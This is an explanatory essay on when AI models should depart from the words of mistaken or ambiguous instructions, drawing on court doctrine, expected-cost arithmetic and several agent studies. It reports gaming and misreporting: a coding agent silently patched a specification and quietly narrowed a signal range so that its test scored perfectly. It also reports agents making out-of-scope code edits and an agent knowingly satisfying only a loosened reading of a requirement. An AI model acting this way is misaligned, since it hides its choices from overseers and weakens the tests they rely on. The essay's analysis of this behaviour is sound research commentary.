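# How language models respond to mistaken or absurd-seeming instructions

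## When a reader should depart from the words of an instruction

Language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Companies sell them as assistants that answer questions, edit documents, write software and operate other programs. People instruct them in ordinary language and sometimes make mistakes. They mistype, name the wrong file, swap "more" and "less", or give a rule that works in every case except the current one. A bad instruction can do much more harm when the assistant can delete files or send payments than when it only writes replies.

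A model's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it acts on. The interpretive threshold is how sure the model has to be that the principal's words misstate what the principal meant before it departs from those words. Researchers want to know what this threshold is.

Suppose an office manager types, "We're short of disk space. Delete the backups less than 90 days old." Taken literally, this would delete the recent backups and keep the old ones, the reverse of how most offices free up space. The manager probably meant "more than". But if a virus got into the system two months ago, the recent copies are the ones to delete, and a busy manager may not have explained that.

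The assistant can delete the recent backups, which is literal compliance. It can delete the old ones and report only that the job is finished, a silent repair. It can delete the old ones and add that it took "less" to mean "more", a disclosed repair. Or it can leave the disk alone and either ask or decline. (An assistant that deletes the recent backups and remarks that the request looked odd has still complied literally, though the remark is evidence that it noticed.)

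A reader makes a missed repair by following mistaken wording, and a false repair by "correcting" wording that the principal intended. Unless the reader gets better at telling mistakes from real wishes, making fewer errors of one kind will mean making more of the other.

### Whether, how far, and whether to tell

A reader has to decide whether to depart from the words of an instruction and, if so, how far to go and whether to tell the principal. Measurements often combine these three decisions, though a reader can easily get one right and another wrong. For example, an assistant might read "less" as "more", delete the old backups, and then rewrite the backup schedule so that the disk never fills again. It has understood the manager but gone too far, even if it reports both changes fully and honestly.

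Two terms below describe ways of going too far. Over-editing means fixing code successfully but changing more than the fix required. An out-of-scope action, such as adding the new backup schedule, is one that the request neither stated nor implied but that the model takes while doing a legitimate task.

### What courts allow themselves

Judges also have to act on other people's words, and they have long written about when they think it right to change them. They distinguish between two situations that seem similar at first.

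One case is the drafting slip, wording that the author did not mean to write, which lawyers call a scrivener's error. In 2005 the US Congress passed a law on class actions that allowed a party to appeal certain rulings if it applied to the appeals court "not less than 7 days after entry of the order". As written, the clause makes a party wait a week before applying and then sets no deadline. In *Amalgamated Transit Union Local 1309 v. Laidlaw Transit Services* (2006), three judges on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read the phrase as "not more than", which made a petition that arrived 43 days after the order too late. The judges admitted that it troubled them to replace a word with its opposite. They also excused the lateness in this case by treating the petition and an earlier, timely notice as a single timely filing.

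When the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Laidlaw* in May 2006, six judges dissented. They argued that only obvious clerical faults, such as misplaced punctuation or a reference to the wrong subsection, count as scrivener's errors. The 7-day clause, they said, was grammatical and easy to understand, and Congress had used "not less than" elsewhere to create waiting periods with no upper limit. They also noted that the Senate report on which the panel relied was dated ten days after the President signed the bill. Finally, they asked what other words Congress could have chosen if it had wanted a waiting period. The same problem arises outside statutes, because an author can't ask for something odd if the reader corrects every odd phrase.

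Other courts split on the same words. By the summer of 2008 five appeals courts had read "less" as "more", according to Bexis (2008), writing on a blog about drug and device law. The Seventh Circuit then refused. Judge Frank Easterbrook saw perfectly well that a literal reading gave the losing side forever to appeal, and still compared the swap to the commandments that keep changing on the barn wall in *Animal Farm*. The court found its deadline elsewhere, in a general 30-day limit in the appellate rules, as FindLaw's summary of *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc* (2008) records. A year later the U.S. Congress (2009) replaced the phrase with "not more than 10 days". The legislators of 2009 were not quite those of 2005, but readers of a disputed text seldom get better evidence that it contained a slip. (The same act lengthened several other time limits, so the change from seven to ten is no sign that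 the courts had misjudged the number.)

The other situation is the absurd result, where correctly written words lead to an outcome that no reasonable person would accept in the case at hand. The statute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Kirby* (1868) contained no drafting error. It set a fine for anyone who "knowingly and wilfully" obstructed the mail. Kirby, a Kentucky sheriff, boarded a steamboat and arrested a mail carrier on warrants for murder, and federal prosecutors indicted him. The Court held that general terms should not be read to produce absurd consequences and that legislators presumably intend exceptions that avoid them. It cited the old examples of a Bologna law against drawing blood in the streets, which did not apply to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed in a fit, and a law against prison-breaking, which did not apply to a prisoner who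 fled a fire. *Kirby* is not purely an example of avoiding an absurd result, because the Court also relied on the word "wilfully", which it took to cover only people who meant to hold up the mail.

If an instruction contains a slip, the reader corrects the wording and applies the corrected version every time, but if it leads to an absurd result, the reader keeps the wording and makes an exception. For example, an office rule that nobody may enter the server room after six contains no typo and should still apply tomorrow evening, but it should not keep out the fire brigade if there is a fire tonight. Experiments can test how far ordinary people agree with judges about such cases.

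For slips, English law has a compact test. The House of Lords' *Inco Europe Ltd and Others v. First Choice Distribution* (2000) grew out of a lost cargo of nickel and turned on an amendment to a statute about appeals. Parliament had labelled the amendment "consequential", meaning mere tidying up after a new act. Read literally, it abolished a right of appeal that no report or consultation paper had proposed to touch. Lord Nicholls held that before adding, omitting or substituting words a court must be "abundantly sure" of:

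1. the intended purpose of the provision;
2. the fact that the draftsman and Parliament failed, by inadvertence, to give effect to that purpose;
3. the substance of what Parliament would have enacted, though not the exact words, had anyone noticed the error.

He called knowledge of the substance crucial, because a court without it would be legislating. Even a court that is sure of all three points may decline to make the change if it is too large, or if the subject, such as criminal law, requires a strict reading.

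The purpose of an instruction and whether its wording was a slip bear on whether to depart from the words, while the substance of what the writer meant bears on how far. Substance needs its own test because a reader can be sure that an instruction contains a mistake without knowing how to correct it. Suppose an instruction says to "send the contract to Dana in accounts", but Dana works in the legal department and accounts has a Dan. The words don't show whether the name or the department is wrong, so the reader should ask who was meant.

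Lord Nicholls did not need to add a condition that courts disclose their corrections, because courts publish their reasons. He openly acknowledged that he was reading words into the statute, and a legislature that dislikes such a reading can find it and amend the law. When an assistant corrects an instruction without saying so, the principal may never learn of the change and so have no chance to object.

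Textualists, who hold that judges should apply the enacted words and not reconstruct what legislators had in mind, especially distrust the absurdity doctrine. Manning (2003), in *The Absurdity Doctrine*, argued that a strange phrase may have been needed to get a bill passed, for reasons nobody can now recover, and that a judge who removes it undoes a compromise. Staszewski (2006), in *Avoiding Absurdity*, replied that this view of lawmaking relies on contested economic theories that treat legislators as self-interested traders, and that when lawmakers did not foresee a result, a court that avoids needless harm serves the common good that legislation is supposed to embody. Some textualists would still let judges correct drafting errors. Ohlendorf (2011), in *Textualism and the Problem of Scrivener's Error*, looked for a way to accept such corrections while rejecting the absurdity doctrine.

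Manning's bargain is hard to find in most instructions to a language model, because one person typed them in a hurry. A company's standing instructions come closer, because they contain lines from the legal, sales and support departments. The objection's point about reasons the reader cannot see does apply to models, since a model usually knows very little about the principal's situation. It would not know about the virus in the manager's office.

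### A threshold from the costs of two errors

Requiring readers to be "abundantly sure" of a mistake before correcting it guards against false corrections but not missed ones. Doerfler (2016), in *The Scrivener's Error*, made this complaint about the American standard, which lets courts correct only "absolutely clear" mistakes. Courts also misread a statute when they miss a real error, so a rule that guards only against imagined ones produces systematic misreading. Doerfler's example is *King v. Burwell*, in which a likely but not certain drafting error nearly brought down the main US health insurance law.

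Doerfler's later *How Clear is “Clear”?* (2023) argues that a text is "clear" when it is clear enough for present purposes. Under some doctrines, courts that remain unsure must lean a particular way. The merit of such a doctrine depends on whether one kind of mistake is worse than the other, and by how much, which can be expressed in simple arithmetic.

Let p be the probability that the wording is a mistake. Let C_obey be the cost of obeying a mistake, and C_override the cost of overriding a real wish. A reader who obeys pays C_obey only if the wording was wrong, so the expected cost is p × C_obey. A reader who departs pays C_override only if the wording was right, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_override. Departing is the better choice when

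p × C_obey > (1 − p) × C_override.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (C_obey + C_override) > C_override, and so the threshold is

p* = C_override / (C_override + C_obey).

The formula assumes that the right choice has no cost and that the reader knows how to correct the instruction. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) treats the same problem in general form for automatic classifiers. The underlying principle, given in the slides for LMU Munich's *Advanced Machine Learning* course, is to choose the option with the smallest expected cost, which is sometimes the less probable one. If C_obey is nine times C_override, p* is 0.1, so a reader should depart from the words when the chance that they are mistaken is above 10%, even if they are probably correct.

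In a low-stakes, reversible version of the backups example, the manager asks only for a *list* of backups less than 90 days old. The times here are invented. If "less" was a slip, following the instruction literally produces the wrong list and wastes 5 minutes of the manager's time. If "less" was meant, silently correcting it also produces the wrong list, and the manager may work from it for 15 minutes before noticing, because the list doesn't show the change. A note at the top cuts that to about 1 minute.

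In the high-stakes version, the assistant *deletes* the backups. Losing the recent ones counts as a loss of 250 minutes, since someone can copy the live files again. The old backups hold the only copies of finished projects, so their loss is permanent, and 1,000 minutes is a modest estimate of the harm. A note afterwards saves the manager perhaps 50 minutes of searching but doesn't restore any files.

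| Task | C_obey | C_override, silent repair | p*, silent repair | C_override, disclosed repair | p*, disclosed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the backups | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Delete the backups | 250 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 950 | 0.79 |

Disclosure transforms the cheap case. A reader who is 60 percent sure of a slip should not repair the list silently, but should repair it with a note. The note works because the manager can still undo the error, and for the same reason it does almost nothing for the deletion. (A note attached to literal compliance would cut C_obey in the same way. With a list, telling the manager about the doubt does more good than picking the right reading.)

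The silent thresholds in the table are nearly equal, although the deletion puts far more at risk. The formula uses only the ratio of the two losses, so multiplying both by a hundred does not change p*. This seems to conflict with *High-Stakes Interpretation* (Doerfler 2018), which argues that a reader needs more justification to act on an interpretation as the stakes rise. In Doerfler's example, a traveller who has checked the timetable can say she knows the train comes at seven, but her claim becomes doubtful, on the same evidence, once she absolutely must be on time. The two views are compatible if the reader has a safe alternative to acting.

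An assistant can also ask what the manager meant. Suppose a question takes 3 minutes of the manager's time. With the list, a disclosed repair by a reader who is 60 percent sure of a slip would lose an expected 0.4 minutes, so asking would be a nuisance. With the deletion, even a reader who is 90 percent sure of a slip would lose an expected 225 minutes by obeying and 95 by making a disclosed repair. Asking loses the least time at any level of sureness between about 1 percent and 99.7 percent. High stakes widen the range of sureness in which a reader should ask, even when they don't change p*. Legal doctrine offers little guidance on when to ask, because a court has to decide the case before it and cannot send the legislature a question.

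A consistent reader therefore adjusts the threshold for departing from an instruction's words as the consequences of a mistake change.

### Spotting a mistake and acting on it

If a model repairs 84 percent of the slips that an experimenter plants in its instructions, that figure does not show the model's threshold for departing from the words. The model may have left the other slips alone because it failed to detect them, or because it detected them and still followed the instructions as written. Judge Easterbrook, for example, followed the phrase "not less than 7 days" as written, although he saw what was odd about it as clearly as the judges who rewrote it.

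Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people and machines pick a signal out of noise, separates the two. It treats each odd instruction as giving the reader some strength of evidence for a mistake. Mistaken wording tends to give more of it than intended wording, but the two ranges overlap. Ability is the distance between them, written d′. Willingness is the point on the scale at which the reader starts to depart, the criterion c; a low c belongs to a reader who departs readily. An experimenter can estimate both from two rates, H for the share of mistaken wordings that the reader repairs and F for the share of intended wordings that the reader "repairs" as well:

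d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50 percent at zero, 84 percent at about +1 and 2 percent at about −2. The method assumes that both distributions of evidence are bell-shaped and equally wide. Three hypothetical readers illustrate what the second rate adds.

| Reader | Repairs of mistaken wording (H) | "Repairs" of intended wording (F) | Ability d′ | Criterion c |
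|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 84% | 2% | 3 | +0.5 |
| C | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 |

C notices errors exactly as well as A but is slower to act, and B is by far the most perceptive of the three. An experimenter who planted only mistakes would instead rank A and B as equals and C as the worst at noticing errors. To see the real differences, the experimenter needs both mistaken and intentional odd wording, ideally the same sentence in two settings. For example, the manager's instruction could appear once in an ordinary office and once in an office where an earlier message mentions the virus.

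The right criterion also depends on how common mistakes are. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who applied signal detection theory to a debate about how much evidence scientists should demand, stress that setting such a criterion requires base rates. If the two errors are equally harmful and only one odd instruction in ten is a mistake, a reader should depart from the words only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely if the instruction is a mistake as if it is intended. If nine in ten are mistakes, the evidence need only be more than one-ninth as likely. A test in which almost every oddity is a planted error therefore favors a reader who corrects freely, but the same reader could do damage where people often mean the odd things they write.

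### Where a model's threshold could come from

A language model's threshold for departing from an instruction's words comes largely from post-training, not from values of C_obey and C_override that an engineer enters. Post-training follows the initial learning from text and turns a text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model example answers to imitate. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they give it pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they reward outputs that pass an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. Any of these methods could make a model follow instructions more or less literally, whatever standards for reading instructions its developer has published.

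In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) also draw the comparison with law. They point out that developers train models on written principles without safeguards such as precedent and appeal, which keep judges' readings of a statute consistent. They tested two substitutes, rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the interpreting models which method of interpretation to use, on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each made a panel of interpreting models agree more often on whether a response complied with a rule. But greater agreement doesn't show that models depart from the literal wording when they should, since a panel can agree on reading every mistake literally.

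The right response to an instruction can depend on more than a model's training, because a model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, permissions and standing instructions. Claude Code and Codex CLI, two programs for writing software with a model, are harnesses. One harness may move deleted backups to a recycling folder, while another may erase them permanently. Even if the model and the manager's instruction were the same in both, stopping to ask would be worthwhile only in the one that erases them.

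## Experiments that plant mistakes in text and task specifications

The simplest way to learn how a model treats a mistake is to plant one. Because experimenters know the original wording, they can tell whether the model copied the mistake, corrected it, or made a new one. Deciding what the model should have done is harder, and the answer depends on whether it was asked to copy the text or follow it as an instruction.

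### Misspelled words in text to be copied

Many organisations now use vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to transcribe pictures of pages. Older optical character recognition (OCR) programs identify characters by their shapes and contain almost no information about which words are likely. A vision-language model has learned a great deal about likely words, and it sometimes replaces the word on the page with the one that would normally appear in that sentence.

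Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often this happens. They took 1,455 passages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5 percent of the characters in each, and rendered every passage as a clean, fully legible page. The right answer was the altered text, mistakes included. They used three kinds of alteration:

- Scrambling shuffles the letters inside a word but keeps the first and last in place, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd".
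- Visual substitution swaps letters for similar-looking ones, as in "stsndord".
- Random substitution replaces all the letters, as in "xkpmewqi".

Fifteen systems copied the pages. The general-purpose models were asked only to extract the text, with no mention of errors. On English pages, the alterations caused at most 0.7 extra errors per hundred words in the two traditional OCR programs, between 0.6 and 3.4 in most general-purpose models, and up to 6.9 in a small open model, InternVL3.5-4B. Gemini 3 Flash made at most 0.2 extra errors per hundred words, so a model can know a language well and still copy misspelled text faithfully.

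Many of these errors were ordinary misreadings, so Lee and colleagues counted how often the wrong answer for a scrambled word was exactly the original, correctly spelled word. This was true of none of the errors made by the traditional programs and Gemini 3 Flash, 24 percent of those made by GPT-5.4 mini, and 59 percent of those made by olmOCR-2, a model built for reading documents. The models copied the great majority of scrambled words correctly. Multiplying these percentages by each model's error rate on scrambled words shows that GPT-5.4 mini restored the original spelling of about 0.8 percent of all scrambled words, and olmOCR-2 about 2.8 percent. An English page in the test had about 44 scrambled words, so olmOCR-2 silently corrected roughly one per page. A person checking the output could easily miss the change because the corrected word looks right.

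Scrambling some words on a page also caused more errors in the unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B got 2.9 percent of those words wrong, compared with 0.4 percent on clean pages.

To see why a model restores some words and not others, Lee and colleagues highlighted one word on each English page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to name it. The model restored 4.9 percent of scrambled words and 6.0 percent of visually altered ones, but no random strings, which resemble no real word. It restored 8 to 10 percent of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. The researchers also compared the model's internal activity for the altered and original pages. Of the 20 scrambled words the model restored, 19 were in the quarter of cases where that activity was most similar.

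Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but fails to act on it. Their evidence is that some of its layers give more weight to the highlighted word when its letters are scrambled. But their comparison of internal activity supports the opposite conclusion at least as strongly. If the model restores a word mainly when "prbolem" and "problem" produce almost the same activity, it may barely have detected the mistake.

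They also tried a longer instruction that told two small models not to correct anything, warned that the document might contain typos or scrambled words, and asked for an exact copy. The extra errors from scrambling fell from 2.0 to 1.1 per hundred words with Qwen3-VL-4B, and from 1.5 to 1.0 with Qwen3.5-4B. On clean pages, the same instruction made both models slightly worse, raising Qwen3-VL-4B's errors from 0.3 to 0.7 per hundred words. These figures cover errors of every kind, so they can't be used to tell how many silent corrections the models still made. For a user who needs an exact copy, switching to a different system is probably a better first step than changing the prompt.

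### Misspelled words in a request

When a request contains a misspelling, people want the model to work out what they meant. In *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check 500 messages that people had sent to chatbots, and it flagged typos, grammatical mistakes or irrelevant material in more than 40 percent of them. The researchers then added these kinds of noise, as well as typical speech recognition and OCR errors, to multiple-choice exam questions. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 2.5 to 8.2 percent, depending on the noise, and grammatical mistakes did the least harm. Those models are long out of date, but it is still sensible to judge how a model handles requests by whether it gives the same answer as it would have given without the typos.

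Suppose someone types "Please transcirbe this letter" and attaches a letter containing the word "recieve". The assistant should treat "transcirbe" as "transcribe" and leave "recieve" alone. The spelling of the request stops mattering once the assistant has understood it, but the words of the letter are what the person asked for. A historian might use the spelling to work out who wrote the letter, and a lawyer might need to know that a contract names "Jonh Smith".

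An assistant told to copy a letter containing "recieve" has no reason to correct the spelling, even if it is certain the writer made a mistake. The interpretive threshold doesn't apply, because the instruction to copy is clear. A model that habitually reads odd strings as likely words will therefore do well with requests and badly with copying, and testing only one would give a misleading idea of how well it reads.

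### Errors that nobody asked the model to look for

A false premise in a question does more harm than a typo. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that Ortegal, a district in Galicia, has three municipalities, then names one and asks for the other two. Ortegal has four. When the researchers told a model to check the question for mistakes first, it corrected the number and listed the remaining three. Without that instruction, GPT-4o accepted the premise and answered with Mañón, which is in Ortegal, and Val de San Vicente, which is not.

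The dataset contains nearly 15,000 faulty prompts like this one and an equal number of sound questions from an existing trivia collection. GPT-4o did most of the writing for the faulty prompts, and people checked samples. The faults were language errors, missing information, false facts and bad logic. Thirteen models were given the prompts with no hint that something might be wrong, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer detected an error, identified it correctly, corrected it, and advised the user on how to ask better. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only when a model catches most errors and raises few false alarms.

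The models averaged 47 for detecting an error and 23 for correcting it accurately. Claude 3.5 did best, with an average of 51 over all the measures, and GPT-4o averaged 37. These are models from 2024, so the levels say little about current systems. The differences between kinds of error are more interesting. GPT-4o scored as follows:

| Error in the prompt | Detection | Accurate correction |
|---|---|---|
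| Spelling, grammar or punctuation | 6.5 | 13.3 |
| Missing information | 40.6 | 7.8 |
| Bad logic | 41.5 | 30.9 |
| False facts | 73.0 | 41.6 |

Zeng and colleagues count the low score for language errors as a failure, but most people who misspell a word in a question would rather have the answer than a remark about their spelling. If the meaning is plain, a silent correction does them no harm. GPT-4o also scored higher for correcting language errors than for detecting them, perhaps because it sometimes used the right spelling in its answer without mentioning the wrong one. The scoring penalizes a model almost as much for silently working around a typo as for accepting a false premise, though only an answer built on the false premise misleads anyone.

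Missing information is a more serious weakness. If a user asks about "the mayor" without naming a town, the model can't know which town is meant, so the useful response is to ask. GPT-4o gave advice on improving the question more often for this kind of error than for others, but still scored only 48.

Much of the problem seems to be that models don't point out errors they can detect. Llama 3.1 8B's detection score rose from 42 to 73 after it saw a single worked example of an answer that pointed out an error. One example can't teach a model many new facts, so it must already have been able to detect many of the errors it hadn't pointed out. Supervised fine-tuning on the benchmark's training examples raised Qwen 2.5 32B's score from 51 to 98. That score may overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the faulty and sound questions came from different sources and a trained model could learn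 to tell them apart by style. The test also contains no odd wording that the user intended, so it doesn't measure how often the trained models would "correct" a legitimate request.

### Two agents and one faulty specification

A specification sets out what a programmer or software agent has to build or run. If it contains a mistake, an agent may finish hours of work before anybody reads the result. Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, gave the same specification to two coding agents, Claude Code running Anthropic's models and Codex running OpenAI's. The specification contained errors that seem to have been accidental, which makes them more realistic than most planted errors.

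The task was to hide 100 simulated signals from colliding black holes in simulated noise from the Einstein Telescope, a planned gravitational-wave detector, and find them again. The search method, matched filtering, compares the noisy data with a bank of template signals and gives each match a signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio above 8 counted as a detection. The document divided the work into seven steps, from estimating the noise to writing a paper on the results. Nobody helped the agents after the start. The two versions differed only in details such as the working folder and the models that wrote the paper.

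Claude Code started work immediately, but Codex first asked whether it should carry out the document, summarise it or check it for technical problems, and began only when told to proceed. Both agents then ran into the same three difficulties.

The document's command for building the template bank included the option `--approximant IMRPhenomD`, which names a mathematical model of the signal. The installed program lacks this option because the user chooses the signal model later, when running the search. The document also listed the 100 signal files as 1 to 100, but the files on the disk were numbered 0 to 99. The program required a noise file containing only columns of numbers, but the agents' first version of that file began with a comment line.

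Claude Code fixed all three mistakes without reporting them and carried on. Codex reported each one, changed the script and restarted the affected step. The scientific results were nearly identical. Both agents built about 3,400 templates and recovered all 100 signals, but Claude Code took 3.4 minutes and Codex took 15.9.

In the second run, Inguglia asked for weaker signals, with signal-to-noise ratios of 7 to 50, to see how the search performed near the detection limit. Codex drew its target ratios from 7 to 50 and missed one signal, whose ratio came out at 7.97. Claude Code drew its targets from 8 to 48 without mentioning the change, and found every signal. Neither agent raised the question of how to treat a range that began below the detection limit.

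The change to the file numbers easily passes Lord Nicholls's test of purpose, inadvertence and substance. The author wanted to use all 100 signals, there were exactly 100 files, and confusing counting from 0 with counting from 1 is one of the most common programming mistakes. A literal reader would have looked for file 100, which did not exist, and left file 0 unused.

Dropping the option also passes, though with slightly more doubt about the substance. Nobody deliberately writes a command that cannot run, and the search stage could still use the signal model, as the document also required. An author who cared a great deal about the model might have wanted a different program to build the bank, but the document named this one.

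Inguglia counts the comment line among the errors in the specification, but the line was in a file that the agents had produced. Removing it did not override anything the author wanted, so the conditions for correcting a slip don't apply.

Changing the range was not justified. The second run was meant to test the search close to its limit, and including a few signals just below the limit is a good way to do that. Nothing suggests that the author typed 7 by accident. By starting at 8, Claude Code all but guaranteed a perfect score and removed the part of the test most likely to reveal a weakness. It is also unclear what the correct instruction was supposed to be, since even a reader who thought 7 should be 8 would have no reason to lower 50 to 48. Inguglia is less critical, treating the instruction as ambiguous and calling Claude Code's version the more conservative one for checking that the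 program works. But if the instruction was ambiguous, Claude Code could not be abundantly sure which aim was intended, and it should have mentioned its choice.

Passing the legal test would justify a correction, but the agent should still report it. After Claude Code's repairs, the document still contained the bad option and the wrong file numbers, which could mislead the next person to use it. Codex spent most of its extra time restarting steps, and Claude Code could have reported its corrections in three lines of a final report with almost no delay. Inguglia recommends telling agents to list every deviation in their reports on their own work.

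Without being asked, Codex stopped its own first run to rewrite a slow part of the search, so it was not simply the more literal agent.

These findings come from one simple pipeline and two runs. One agent made all three silent repairs in a single run, and another made all three reported repairs in the other run, which is too little evidence to establish a pattern. The runs also differed in both model and harness, so comparing them cannot show whether the silent repairs resulted from the model's training, Claude Code's standing instructions or chance. Inguglia reconstructed the behaviour from logs and the agents' own reports, and offers the findings as hypotheses to test on other work.

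### Bug reports for bugs already fixed

An instruction that was correct when written can also become mistaken later. For example, a user reports a bug and a programmer fixes it, but the report stays in the queue. An agent that later picks up the report has instructions to fix a bug that no longer exists.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, recreated this situation with 200 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of programming tasks with known solutions. They applied the known solution first and then gave the agent the old report. The agent was supposed to leave the program's code alone, though it could add tests, comments or documentation without penalty. The researchers tested five models, mostly in their makers' own harnesses. The agents altered code in 35 to 65 percent of cases, even when the project's history showed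 the fix as the latest change.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone 65 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 61 percent. Adding a sentence that asked them to edit the code lowered these rates to 57 and 37 percent. An instruction to reproduce the bug before fixing it did not help Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The rates rose to 81 and 89 percent only when the instruction also told the agent to report if the bug was no longer there and, in that case, make no changes.

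Transcripts of Sonnet's runs help to explain this. When told to reproduce the bug and fix it, the agent acknowledged in 80 percent of runs that somebody had already fixed it, but left the code alone in only 66 percent. When it had explicit permission to do nothing, both figures were 81 percent. The permission affected what the agent did after noticing the fix much more than whether it noticed. Another model labelled the transcripts, and its labels matched human labels well but far from perfectly. More thinking time, by contrast, had no clear effect on GPT-5.4 mini.

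Gloaguen and colleagues also checked whether it was safe to add the permission to every request. They set up 150 cases in which a weaker model had attempted a fix and failed, so the code still needed work. The table gives the share of cases in which each agent made no change to the code.

| Agent and instruction | Bug fully fixed (no change is right) | Failed fix in place (no change is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
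| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with permission to do nothing | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with permission to do nothing | 88.5% | 93.6% |

In every row, the agent held back at least as often from broken code as from working code. If we treat these rates as hits and false alarms in signal detection theory, d′ is at or below zero. This is too harsh a measure of the agents' ability to tell the two situations apart, because the two columns use different tasks. The failed fixes came from bugs the weaker model had been unable to solve, and Sonnet solved only 27 percent of those bugs when it started from the original code. Still, the permission raised the rates in both columns, as one would expect if it made agents more reluctant to act but no better at judging when to act.

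The agent edits working code in a third of cases, which makes it look too eager, and the researchers call this an action bias. But the same agent usually does nothing when shown a fix that only looks finished, so the study's results give a rather different picture from the one its headline figure suggests.

### Requirements with more than one reading

Some instructions are ambiguous rather than mistaken. A programmer who asks for a list "filtered by" a threshold may want the items above it or those below it. A model writing the code has to pick one, whether or not it mentions the choice.

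Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, wrote four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 small programming tasks. One version asks the program to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program could keep one copy of each number, or drop every number that appears twice and return 1, 3, 5. The researchers had each model answer every version five times and compared how the resulting programs behaved on the same tests.

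The closest measure of unreported choices is how often two answers from the same model to the same task gave different test results. On one set of 164 tasks, ambiguity raised this rate from 14 to 28 percent for GPT-4, from 7 to 17 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6 to 22 percent for Qwen 2.5 Coder. Two users who typed the same sentence could receive programs that did different things. Some of the differences come from ordinary bugs, since answers also differed on the clear versions of the tasks, so only the increase should be attributed to ambiguity. The researchers did not record whether the answers mentioned the other reading.

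Their pass rates are less useful for this purpose. One original task was to find the product of a number's odd digits, but the "vague" version doesn't mention that the digits must be odd. A model that multiplies all the digits follows the instructions as written but fails, because the tests still check for the product of the odd digits, a requirement no reader could have guessed.

When Yang and colleagues asked the models directly whether a requirement was ambiguous, the models mostly said yes, even when it was clear. Claude 3.5 often caught more than 96 percent of the ambiguous versions, but only about half of its warnings were right. If there were equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements, a model that flagged everything would do as well. In the 164-task set, GPT-4 flagged 79 percent of the requirements with an ambiguous word, and 55 percent of its warnings were right. On the same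 assumption of equal numbers, it must also have flagged about 64 percent of the clear requirements, which gives a d′ of only 0.4. A general instruction to ask whenever something is unclear would therefore have made these models ask many pointless questions. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognizing ambiguity.

Users can remove some of the choices themselves. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people each write a small program with GPT-4o. Requiring participants to spell out limits, edge cases and forbidden behaviour beforehand cut failures from unsupported assumptions by 59.5 percent.

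### Clear requirements that an agent reads more loosely

An agent can also find ambiguity in a specification because it is convenient. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to extend a Python library that converts raw data into structured records. When some fields of a record fail to convert, the new feature should keep the fields that converted and let the user supply new data for the rest. The specification required a function that fixed the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had converted.

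The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, as the specification required. But then any failed field that the new data did not cover would lose its original error message, which the agent preferred to keep. It switched to merging all the new data into the record, which could overwrite good fields. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable" and settled on a looser sense of "preserving" that allowed it. The program failed two of its 69 tests.

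Wang and Zhang call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. Under their definition, the agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as written but commits to one that does not, because of a premise of its own that does not follow from the task description. The definition excludes cases where the agent never thought of the right design.

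To find such cases, the researchers interrupted agents just before they began to write code on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a collection of long programming assignments. A message that claimed to come from the people who maintained the task description said they might revise it, and asked where the agent had concluded that it could handle a requirement differently. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the replies contained at least one report of satisficing in 61 tasks, and with DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. The reports gave four types of reason:

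| Reason for departing from the requirement | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The words can bear another meaning | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases they cover will not arise | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | 19 | 32 |
| The requirement conflicts with another | 13 | 23 |

A careful human programmer might give any of these reasons, and sometimes they would be sound. Two requirements can conflict, and then an agent has to compromise on at least one. It should tell somebody when that happens, and these agents did so when asked.

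The counts do not show how often agents silently depart from specifications in normal work. Some reports came from agents that were still undecided, and asking an agent where it departed from the requirements may encourage it to find examples. Two other AI agents sorted the reports, and a human author checked only those on which the two agents disagreed.

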